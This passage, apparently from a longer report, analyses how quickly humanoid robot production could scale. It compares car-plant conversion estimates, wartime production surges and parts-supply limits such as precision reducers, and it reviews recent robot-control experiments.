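Carmakers already have factory halls, trained workers and suppliers, and they build about 90 million vehicles a year. If much of that capacity could switch to robots, the first large fleet might arrive within a few years, much sooner than the ten to twenty years Lee allows in his debate with Cotra. Estimates of this kind cover the period from having a robot worth mass-producing to reaching a chosen rate of output. They exclude the time needed to develop the robot and to automate the mines and suppliers that its production depends on.

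### A billion robots by weight

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it produced the same weight of robots as it now does of cars. By his figures, the industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and earns over $2 trillion. Makers of industrial robots produce hundreds of thousands of machines a year and earn tens of billions of dollars.

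Shulman expects robot hands to be the scarcest part at first, because firms make very few of them while no software can use them well. He would staff the converted plants with people directed by AI. Even in an advanced factory, he says, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, which AI could do for them.

Shulman had in mind AI far beyond the human level. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, worked out a version that doesn't need it in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025):

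90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg = about 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this up to a billion and thinks industry could reach that rate "perhaps in under 5 years". He doesn't derive his 50% allowance for conversion losses from any plant, and he asks readers who know manufacturing to improve on it. With Todd's weights, Shulman's 60 million cars would yield a billion robots only if almost 90% of the cars' weight carried over to robots.

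The calculation can also be done in dollars. The car industry's revenue is about $2 trillion a year, which is $2,000 per robot if spread over a billion robots. Todd puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes nearly seventeen doublings, which would bring the price down to about $2,500, so the two methods roughly agree. They would not agree if costs stopped falling at $10,000 per robot, because a billion robots would then cost $10 trillion a year, about five times the car industry's revenue.

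Todd expects the same growth to take much longer without conversion. It would take about 17 years at one doubling a year, or 44 years at 30% a year, a pace he says many large companies have kept up for long periods.

In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, the LessWrong copy of Todd's post, Kokotajlo tried to estimate how fast robot production could grow if humans ran it. He imagined a repeat of the Second World War in which everyone believed humanoid robots were the key to victory. From a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He therefore guessed that robot output could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

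His guess assumes faster growth than the history he based it on. Two years of tenfold growth would take output from 10,000 to a million, and doubling every year from there would take another ten years to reach a billion, for a total of twelve years. Todd noticed the gap too, and replied that five straight years of tenfold growth "sounds like a lot".

### What Detroit converted and what it built

American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, they all switched their workers and facilities to military production. They kept their managers, engineers and much of their equipment, and army trucks were similar enough to civilian ones to be built on existing lines. But they needed new plants for some of the largest weapons. Chrysler had already opened a tank factory outside Detroit in 1941, and Ford made B-24 bombers at Willow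 Run, a plant built on Henry Ford's farmland.

Ford broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941, and the first bomber flew from the plant's airfield in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* reports that the first plane left the assembly line within 14 months of groundbreaking. Ford had promised one bomber an hour but didn't reach that rate until April 1944, when workers on two nine-hour shifts built 453 planes.

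Willow Run, the most famous manufacturing effort of World War II, took three years to go from a bare field to full output, and more than half of that time came after the first plane. Money wasn't the obstacle, and the plant was under intense pressure. Critics nicknamed it "Will it Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on wartime waste, inspected it twice.

Frequent design changes were the main problem. The Army Air Corps released eight changes to the bomber between September 1940 and December 1941, before the plant had built any, and more followed. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so each change required slow, expensive alterations to the line. Ford also had to train a new workforce in classrooms on the site. At its peak, that workforce included more than 15,000 women.

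Anyone converting a plant to make robots today would face the same problem. Humanoid designs are still immature, so a firm that settles on one early may be stuck with its flaws, but if it keeps improving the design, it has to keep rebuilding the line. Modern equipment should help because it is easier to adapt than the steel dies Ford used, although a new gearbox still needs new tooling.

Willow Run also shows that demand can limit a factory's output. By September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month, but the government then cut its order because the war effort was shifting towards Japan and a newer plane. The plant had built 8,685 B-24s when production ended in June 1945, including 1,893 kits that other factories finished.

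### How fast output grew under pressure

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden need forced an industry to grow. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The final column shows how long robot production would take to grow from 10,000 a year to a billion a year at the faster rate.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Years from 10,000 to a billion |
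|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 7 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 8 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 11 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 18 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 22 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 41 |

None of these industries sustained tenfold growth a year, and the fastest grew less than fivefold. Kokotajlo's reading of the aircraft data is roughly right, since a tenfold rise over two years is about 3.2-fold a year, close to the figure for fighters. His mistake was projecting the best year's growth rate over five years.

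Rubber had the highest multiplier partly because the industry began from almost nothing, and it took four years to build even with enormous government funding. Drone makers started in small workshops with no purpose-built factories and still reached more than two million drones a year, so a low multiplier doesn't always mean a slow start.

Denain and Rivière estimate how much each shock sped up the growth already under way, and apply that speedup to robots instead of the wartime rates themselves. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For US fighters, it rose from 1.25 to 2.8, a factor of about 2.2. They then suppose that a shock hits robotics at the end of 2027, when firms are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The shock would raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold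 a year, and output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

If growth continued at those rates, output would reach a billion two to four years later, or five to seven years after the shock. That is close to Todd's estimate, but it depends almost entirely on how fast humanoid production is growing before the shock. Denain and Rivière consider the current growth, which starts from a tiny base, anomalous. For mature products such as industrial arms, they think output would double every 10 to 16 months after a similar shock. Arm makers start from 570,000 a year, so at that pace they would need nine to fourteen years to reach a billion. Their separate count of factories and parts also gives lower totals for humanoids than the historical comparison.

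The wartime precedents could overstate or understate how quickly plants would convert to making robots. Robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so firms would have more money and more reason to remove obstacles. But a wartime government can order an entire industry to stop its usual production, while carmakers in peacetime would still have customers. One commenter on Todd's post pointed out that these customers would pay more for cars as plants switched over. Todd replied that converting only half the plants would still yield half a billion robots a year.

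Some plants converted faster during the pandemic. In spring 2020 General Motors began making ventilators at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, using a design from Ventec, a small medical company. It took about five months to deliver the 30,000 that the US government had ordered. In Britain, a group of aerospace, car and motor-racing firms built more than 13,000 in about three months. These cases show how fast engineers can set up a new line when the design already exists and the government makes the work a priority. But 30,000 ventilators is a small run for a carmaker, and robots need joints that can withstand lifting things all day, which ventilators don't. Denain and Rivière treat Covid-era production surges as more distant comparisons.

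### Plants that have switched, or are switching

A single plant can change over in less than a year. Denain and Rivière give 8 to 10 months for Ford's conversion of its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles, and 6 to 10 months for American retooling in general. A new plant usually takes two years or more in the West, so conversion saves at least a year there. It saves little in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months and most new factories take 10 to 12.

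Those times end at or near the first output, and the Willow Run dates show how much work can remain after that. Louisville's conversion was also only from one kind of car to another. Switching from cars to robots is a bigger change, and Tesla is now attempting it in Fremont, California.

Tesla closed its Model S and Model X lines at its Fremont plant, and by July it was installing the first lines for its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Removing the old lines took 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026). *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that early production had begun. He said Tesla had installed most of a line able to make a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer".

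If he is right, Fremont will go from making cars to making robots in volume in about a year and a half, half the time Ford needed at Willow Run. But Tesla's October update gave no capacity or production rate, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) points out, and the company said that both the robot's design and its production process could still change. Tesla plans to use the first robots to collect training data and expects to ship to customers in 2027.

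Tesla produced about 50,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the year to March 2026, and some of those were Cybertrucks made in Texas, not on the old lines. At the planned million robots a year, the new line would therefore make at least twenty robots for every car it replaced. Todd's estimate requires only about nine, so his figure for final assembly will look conservative if Tesla gets anywhere near its target.

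However, Tesla kept the building but replaced the production lines, reusing little of the machinery, and buildings may be the easier part to get. At a second Optimus site in Texas, builders cleared the land in late March 2026 and had most of the main steel frame up by September, according to Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*. Denain and Rivière also think the larger job is inside the building, where engineers have to install and test precision equipment and work out the process.

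Other manufacturers are moving more slowly, even Hyundai, which controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 Atlas humanoids into Hyundai and Kia plants over the next few years (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, 2026). It intends to build a new American plant that can make 30,000 of them a year (IT之家, *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂*, 2026). Atlas is due to start by sorting parts in Georgia in 2028, and Hyundai hopes to have it assembling them by 2030.

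Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer of electronics, would be an obvious candidate to convert its plants to making robots. In July 2026 it took a $9 million stake, tiny for a company of its size, in a shell company linked to the humanoid maker Agility Robotics (Tu 2026, *Foxconn deepens humanoid robotics bet with US$9 million stake in Agility-linked SPAC*). At its annual technology show that autumn, robots got less attention than the year before, and Foxconn emphasised industrial and medical machines over humanoids (Liao 2026, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*). Foxconn's caution doesn't prove that conversion is hard, since today's humanoids can't yet do enough to justify it.

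### Weight, suppliers and joints

Critics of Todd's estimate mostly object to his use of weight. Several commenters argued that a kilogram of robot, with its many motors and joints, would need much more machine time than a kilogram of car. Todd agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for this, though he added that lighter parts apparently make the work easier and that some of the robots wouldn't be humanoid.

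Comparing floor space suggests a larger correction. Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. At that density, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The two robot totals in *AI 2027* also differ by a factor of ten. But Agility's plant currently makes only a few hundred robots a year, so its density is a projection, as is Tesla's figure of twenty robots per car. The two projections differ by a factor of about twenty, and output at Tesla's Fremont plant over the next year or two should show which is more accurate.

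A reader with manufacturing experience also objected, in a comment on Todd's post, that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on suppliers of pumps, seats and gauges, which have suppliers of their own, and one missing memory chip can stop the line.

Tesla's recent experience supports him. In mid-2026 it had spare assembly capacity, and the main limit on building more cars was the supply of battery packs. On that year's second-quarter earnings call, Musk said Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up, because every part is new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing firms. For Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. He expects output to stay low for a long time at first.

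Kokotajlo had argued the opposite. He said that cars and humanoids share their basic ingredients (batteries, motors, chips and sensors), and that carmakers even need some huge presses that robot makers can do without. The two descriptions can both be true. A firm that winds motors for car windows has a head start over a firm beginning from nothing, but the change still takes time because it has to design, test and tool up for a motor that fits in a wrist. Most of the wartime suppliers probably relied on a similar head start.

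The manufacturing reader also doubted that car plants could work precisely enough to build humanoid robots. He compared humanoids to surgical robots and to the chambers inside chip-making machines, which cost about $3 million each and which technicians still build by hand. He expected every robot to need long testing and calibration, and the path from laboratory to mass production to take twenty years.

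Some of this seems too pessimistic. He had in mind a body with 240 independent movements, whereas the production version of Atlas has 56. Kokotajlo replied to similar doubts that the first useful robots could be crude. They might work at half speed, need to be plugged in often and wear out within a year, and still be good enough for factories and building sites. Precision reducers, the compact gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force in a robot's joints, need accuracy in micrometres but no clean room, according to Denain and Rivière. They are therefore well within reach of ordinary precision engineering, though they require much more precision than a car door.

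Crude robots may wear out sooner and need more repairs. Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, so building a billion a year would sustain a fleet of three billion. If robots lasted only one year, the same factories would sustain a fleet of one billion. One commenter calculated that a car driven twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need perhaps two new engines and three transmissions. He estimated that maintaining it would cost more than twice its price each year, whereas Todd had allowed a third of the price for a robot.

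The same commenter described flying into Monterrey, Mexico, on planes full of technicians going to service the automated factories there. Todd expects robot repair shops to become as common as garages, which would reduce the travel. The shops would still need mechanics, who would at first be human. IT之家 reports that a Hyundai vice-chairman, responding to public fears of job losses, said that running, training and maintaining the robots will still require human staff.

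## Counting robots, factories and parts

The manufacturing reader who answered Todd expected suppliers to limit robot production more than factories would. Denain and Rivière looked for such limits by comparing the parts in a robot with the world's yearly output of each part. They estimate the rate of robot production three years after a sudden jump in demand for capable robots.

### What the world makes now

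Denain and Rivière estimate 2025 output for five types of robot, along with how quickly each type's output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | 2025 output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

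Robot arms do most of the robot work in today's factories, and their output is growing more slowly than that of other types of robot. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%. At that rate, yearly installations would double in a little under seven years.

Denain and Rivière calculate that firms would make about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031 if output kept doubling every six months, but only about a million if it doubled once a year. They don't trust the faster trend, partly because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

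The other problem is that few humanoids are bought for factory work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Only about 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehouses (5%). Past sales are a poor guide to future sales, because demand for entertainment robots could disappear and demand for robots that can do a factory job could be thousands of times larger. Denain and Rivière put more weight on the quadruped trend, because customers buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work.

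Humanoid robot output has kept rising quickly in 2026, though counts differ widely. The market-research firm IDC counted almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

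| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry group | over 40,000, from China alone |

The industry group didn't disclose its method. Some of the spread comes from whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped or sold. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. But those figures differ by less than 10%, so the definition of a humanoid probably matters more. Unitree's total of about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026 excludes robots with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

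Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* has the easiest series to compare with Denain and Rivière's, because both start from the same figure. Its forecast of 50,000 for 2026 would mean a doubling time of about seven months. Firms shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the third-quarter pace doubled every nine months, firms would be making about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027, close to the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assume for that date.

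### The parts that run out first

Denain and Rivière start from a bill of materials, a list of every part in a robot and how many of each it needs. They divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot. The smallest answer is the most robots that existing suppliers could support:

maximum robots a year = smallest value of (world output of a part ÷ number needed per robot)

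The smallest answers are for precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. A humanoid needs six, so

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids, since suppliers make about 2 million and each robot needs four. Suppliers also make about 12 million strain wave gears, often called harmonic drives, which fit into tight spaces such as wrists. That is enough for a million robots, which implies twelve per robot and a total of 22 reducers counting all types.

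The table gives Denain and Rivière's ceilings. The last two columns show how many times larger each supply would have to be to support ten million or a billion humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year at present supply | Growth needed for 10 million | Growth needed for a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20× | 2,000× |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20× | 2,000× |
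| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 10× | 1,000× |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8× | 800× |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8× | 800× |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7× | 670× |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4× | 400× |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7× | 270× |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2× | 220× |

Ordinary parts are plentiful. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the 7 billion cameras that firms make each year, and bearings, wiring and batteries aren't close to running short either.

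The ceilings are too high in one respect, because they assume that every part goes to humanoids, while makers of industrial arms and quadrupeds also need reducers. Denain and Rivière's figures imply four planetary reducers per robot, and at that rate the quadrupeds made in 2025 would have used about a tenth of the planetary reducers. But the ceilings for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low, since suppliers publish little about their output.

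Designers can also work around a shortage. Legs can use a large motor with a low gear ratio of 5:1 to 10:1, while arms typically use strain wave gears with ratios of 50:1 to 160:1, according to humanoid.guide's market guide, *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). Low-ratio gearboxes should be easier to make, though the bigger motors need more magnets.

Dexterous hands could make the shortage much worse. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a fairly basic robot without very dexterous hands. They put Tesla's current Optimus at roughly 50 actuators per hand, and estimate that hands like these could at least triple the number of reducers in a robot. Fifty extra reducers would roughly triple the total, from 22 to 72, while fifty in each hand would raise it to 122. If all of these were strain wave gears, present supply would support only about 110,000 to 190,000 humanoids a year. Finger gears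 are also much smaller than the ones suppliers make now, so existing plants might not be able to produce them.

Denain and Rivière think many early customers could do without such hands. Warehouses and light manufacturing don't need them, and better software sometimes makes up for simple hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. That helps with the first few million robots. But full automation also includes tasks like rewiring a control cabinet and freeing a jammed machine, which may be the hardest to do without good hands.

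### How fast the supply could grow

Reducer makers already plan to expand. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million. They reason that reducers need only modest precision compared with computer chips, and that Chinese manufacturers accept low margins, invest heavily and are close to their customers.

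Car suppliers are starting to enter the market for humanoid robot gears. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, has finished testing strain wave gears that it forms instead of cutting, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. The company plans to make them at scale from 2027. Cutting gears is slow, so forming them could raise output without a matching increase in machine tools.

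All these ceilings are global, and much of the supply is in China. Chinese firms made about 85% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, according to a Barclays estimate in Fortune (2026), and over 97% of those shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. IDC puts China's share at about 78%, perhaps because it counted robots sold in China rather than robots made by Chinese firms.

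China seems to have quickly reduced its dependence on foreign robot parts. *Made in China 2025* (Cheung, 2025), testimony given to a US congressional commission in February 2025, listed harmonic drives, torque sensors and high-performance AI chips among the components that China had to get from foreign suppliers. By August 2026, Zhang Feng, the head of the Chinese industry group, said that Chinese manufacturers made everything from key chips to complete robots. He has an interest in saying so, but American evidence points the same way. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Even parts labelled as American rely heavily on Chinese components and materials. A country that lost access to Chinese suppliers would have a much lower ceiling than 500,000.

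Rare-earth magnets are the clearest example. They are used in the compact motors that drive robot joints, and China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them, and Musk told investors that month that the restrictions were affecting Optimus. Total world output is less of a problem at first. If a humanoid needed 3 kg of magnets, building ten million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, out of a world output in the low hundreds of thousands of tonnes. Building a billion a year would take 3 million tonnes, many times what the world makes.

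### Ten million humanoids a year

Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, at the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière expect from Agility's Oregon plant. They estimate that 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, with most of the training done during construction.

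The staffing figure looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and the same ratio across 110 million square feet gives almost 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière note that this method gives a higher number, but they expect large plants to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 is a small share of the world's manufacturing workforce, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to limit robot production. These figures exclude the plants that would make the extra reducers.

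If the demand shock comes at the end of 2027, firms spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. Denain and Rivière then judge what yearly rate the world could reach by the end of 2030.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply grows fast and new factories open on time |
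| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

Production of quadruped robots could be somewhat higher, with a central estimate of 8 to 15 million a year, because they are simpler and need fewer small reducers.

Market forecasters, who don't assume a shock, expect much less. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), published in April, forecast 510,000 humanoids for 2030, and by October IDC had raised its forecast to 750,000. Morgan Stanley has also raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026, from 14,000 at the start of the year to 28,000 and then 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Still, the low end of Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" range is twice IDC's latest forecast, so on these numbers the physical limits would matter only if robots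 became far more useful.

### Why the answer isn't a billion

The billion robots a year that Todd suggested is at least a hundred times any figure in Denain and Rivière's plausible range. Todd allows five years rather than their three, but that explains only a small part of the difference. If reducer supply kept growing 10- to 30-fold every three years, it would support annual production of about 23 to 145 million humanoids after five years and a billion after seven to ten.

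Most of the gap comes from Todd's conversion by weight, which counts a kilogram of car door the same as a kilogram of gearbox. Denain and Rivière count gearboxes separately and find that a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary gearboxes a year, while suppliers make three million today. Even plentiful parts such as batteries would run short at that scale, because a billion robots with 2 kWh batteries would use all the batteries the world now makes.

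Todd's figure would be easier to defend if car suppliers could switch to robot parts as readily as car plants could switch to robots. The car industry already cuts huge numbers of gears for automatic transmissions, though the reducers in robot joints need finer tolerances. If Schaeffler and similar firms can adapt their methods cheaply, current reducer output will be a poor guide to what the industry could make in five years. Schaeffler's first year of volume production should help show whether they can.

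Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligent AI running the expansion and robots building more robots, both of which could speed it up. They expect robot labour to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Before then it probably wouldn't do much, because assembly needs fewer than a million workers and the early delays come from building plants and equipping suppliers. Robots could reduce those delays by putting up buildings faster and running reducer plants through the night, but only once there are enough of them.

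The omission matters more for the later years. If production reached 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the world would probably have fewer than 10 million of them, whereas Binder's model, in which machines do all the work, has over 20 million robots in the United States alone by around the fourth year. Binder assumes robots can be bought at a fixed price and doesn't model reducers separately, so his early figures may be too high. Denain and Rivière's figures may be too low, because their method starts from today's parts list and AI engineers might design a robot that needs far fewer of the scarce parts.

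## Robot experiments: would a better mind be enough for existing bodies?

The number of robots matters only if they can do useful work, and most humanoids can't yet. If Binder is right that human-level AI could run robots much like today's well enough for industry, humanoids might become useful within months of its arrival. If existing bodies aren't good enough, engineers will first have to invent and test better ones.

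A robot may drop a bolt because it reached for the wrong one (a failure of judgement), because it reacted too slowly when the bolt began to slip (a failure of control), or because its gripper can't hold a bolt of that shape, however good the control. Human-level AI should fix bad judgement almost at once. It could fix bad control if it ran fast enough, or if it trained a smaller, faster AI for the purpose. It could fix a bad gripper only by designing a new one, which somebody would then have to build.

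The most useful experiments therefore change the mind and leave the body alone.

### People at the controls

If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, as Binder points out, and have since built underwater structures by remote control. Those machines mostly do one kind of work, so they are weaker evidence about general-purpose robots.

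Humanoids have a shorter record. A remote operator in a virtual-reality headset has used 1X's $20,000 humanoid, NEO, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Humanoids do such chores slowly and clumsily, and Binder has seen none do anything forceful, such as digging or using power tools. He thinks this is because makers design them for homes, where safety matters more than strength. By contrast, industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kg.

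When a person operating a robot remotely fails at a task, the fault may lie in the controls rather than the robot's body. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson writes that operators usually get no good force feedback from the robot's wrists, feel nothing through its fingers, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with one elaborate hand that could move in 22 ways and one plain two-finger gripper. The elaborate hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most jobs. An AI might do better with that hand, since it could control every joint at once. Teleoperation therefore shows the minimum a body can do, and the same body could be capable of a good deal more.

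Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) compares an AI with skilled human operators at folding shirts, using the same pair of heavy industrial arms with imprecise grippers. The people had operated robots for 375 hours on average and had folded shirts with a smaller robot, but never with these arms. The AI's training didn't include any laundry folding on these arms either. It matched the people's first attempts, succeeding 80% of the time according to The Decoder. Experts get better with practice, so these arms can probably do better than 80%.

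### Fast control learned from examples

Large AI models are usually too slow to control a robot's fingers directly. A glass dropped from a metre up hits the floor in under half a second, while some of the best general models take several seconds to choose one move. Robot makers get around this by pairing a slow model for reasoning with a fast one for controlling movement. Google's Gemini Robotics and Helix 02, from the humanoid maker Figure, both work this way. According to the newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, one layer of Helix 02 reasons about the task, another connects the sensors to the motors, and a third controls the whole body. In one demonstration, it ran a humanoid for four minutes without help, completing 61 actions that combined walking with handling objects.

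One weakness of company demonstrations is obvious: the company picks the task. In September 2025 Holson set fifteen tasks for robots, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. A robot had to do each task without a human controlling it, in a single uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as he did. He chose tasks that he thought current methods couldn't manage. For instance, spreading peanut butter should require a sense of force, and turning a sock inside out a hand with many fingers.

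Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had two-finger grippers and no force sensors. They estimated force using cameras near the fingers, which showed, for example, the knife bending and the bread squashing as the robot spread the peanut butter. Holson conceded that he had been wrong about the hardware.

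| Category | Gold-medal task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door that has to be pulled open | Physical Intelligence did it |
| Laundry | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | The gripper was too wide for the sleeve |
| Tools | Unlock a door with a key | Physical Intelligence did it with two grippers, but not one-handed as Holson had asked |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange without a tool | The gripper couldn't do it without a tool |
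| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Physical Intelligence did it |

The robot's body was the limit with both the shirt and the orange. But another company's robot could soon peel an orange with its hands, which Physical Intelligence's gripper couldn't do without a tool. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place* (2026), the Chinese company Xingdong Era's robot did this in April 2026, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had managed with the tool. If that is typical, human-level AI would often need to choose a different existing body, which is much quicker than inventing one.

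These successes are a long way from factory work. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks. Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. He used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away, and now says at least six. He notes that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

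Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, handles unfamiliar tasks better. A single version matches the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, in both success rate and speed. The company also asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task nobody had shown it. A search of the training data found two clips of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage from a public data set. Without help, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

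The robot's success depended heavily on how a person phrased the instructions. BusinessGhana reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early version of the experiment, and 95% of the time after one of the researchers spent about half an hour improving the explanation. The gripper, the motors and the fast controller stayed the same, so nearly all the failures had come from poor direction. Sergey Levine, another of the researchers, says the robot still can't make toast if someone simply asks for toast, though it can if someone walks it through the steps. Breaking a job into steps is a remote task, and human-level AI would be good at it by definition. The experiment involved only one kitchen appliance, but this is the kind of result we would expect if Binder's claim were right.

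### General AI models at the controls

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim another way, by using general AI models to control a robot. These models understand text and images but have no special training for robots. The model receives camera images and specifies a short move, such as 12 millimetres forward. Ordinary software turns this into joint movements and reports what the arm actually did. The same model also plans the job, watches for mistakes and checks whether each step has worked.

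The table gives results from simulated tasks. In the altered versions, the researchers changed the wording, the objects, their positions or the task itself.

| Who controls the arm | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Time per original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model π0.5, trained on the original tasks | 98% | 63% | 6 seconds |
| The same robot model without that training | 0% | 0% | 8 seconds |
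| General models that write code for the robot | 13% | 19% | 346 seconds |
| General model using MotorMind | 67% | 54% | 223 seconds |

The trained robot model almost always succeeds at tasks it has practised, and it is nearly forty times faster than the general model. But its success rate fell to 37% when the researchers moved the objects and to 23% when they changed the task, compared with 52% and 58% for the general model. Factories have both routine work and surprises, so a sensible arrangement would use a fast trained model for the routine work and switch to a general model when something unexpected happens.

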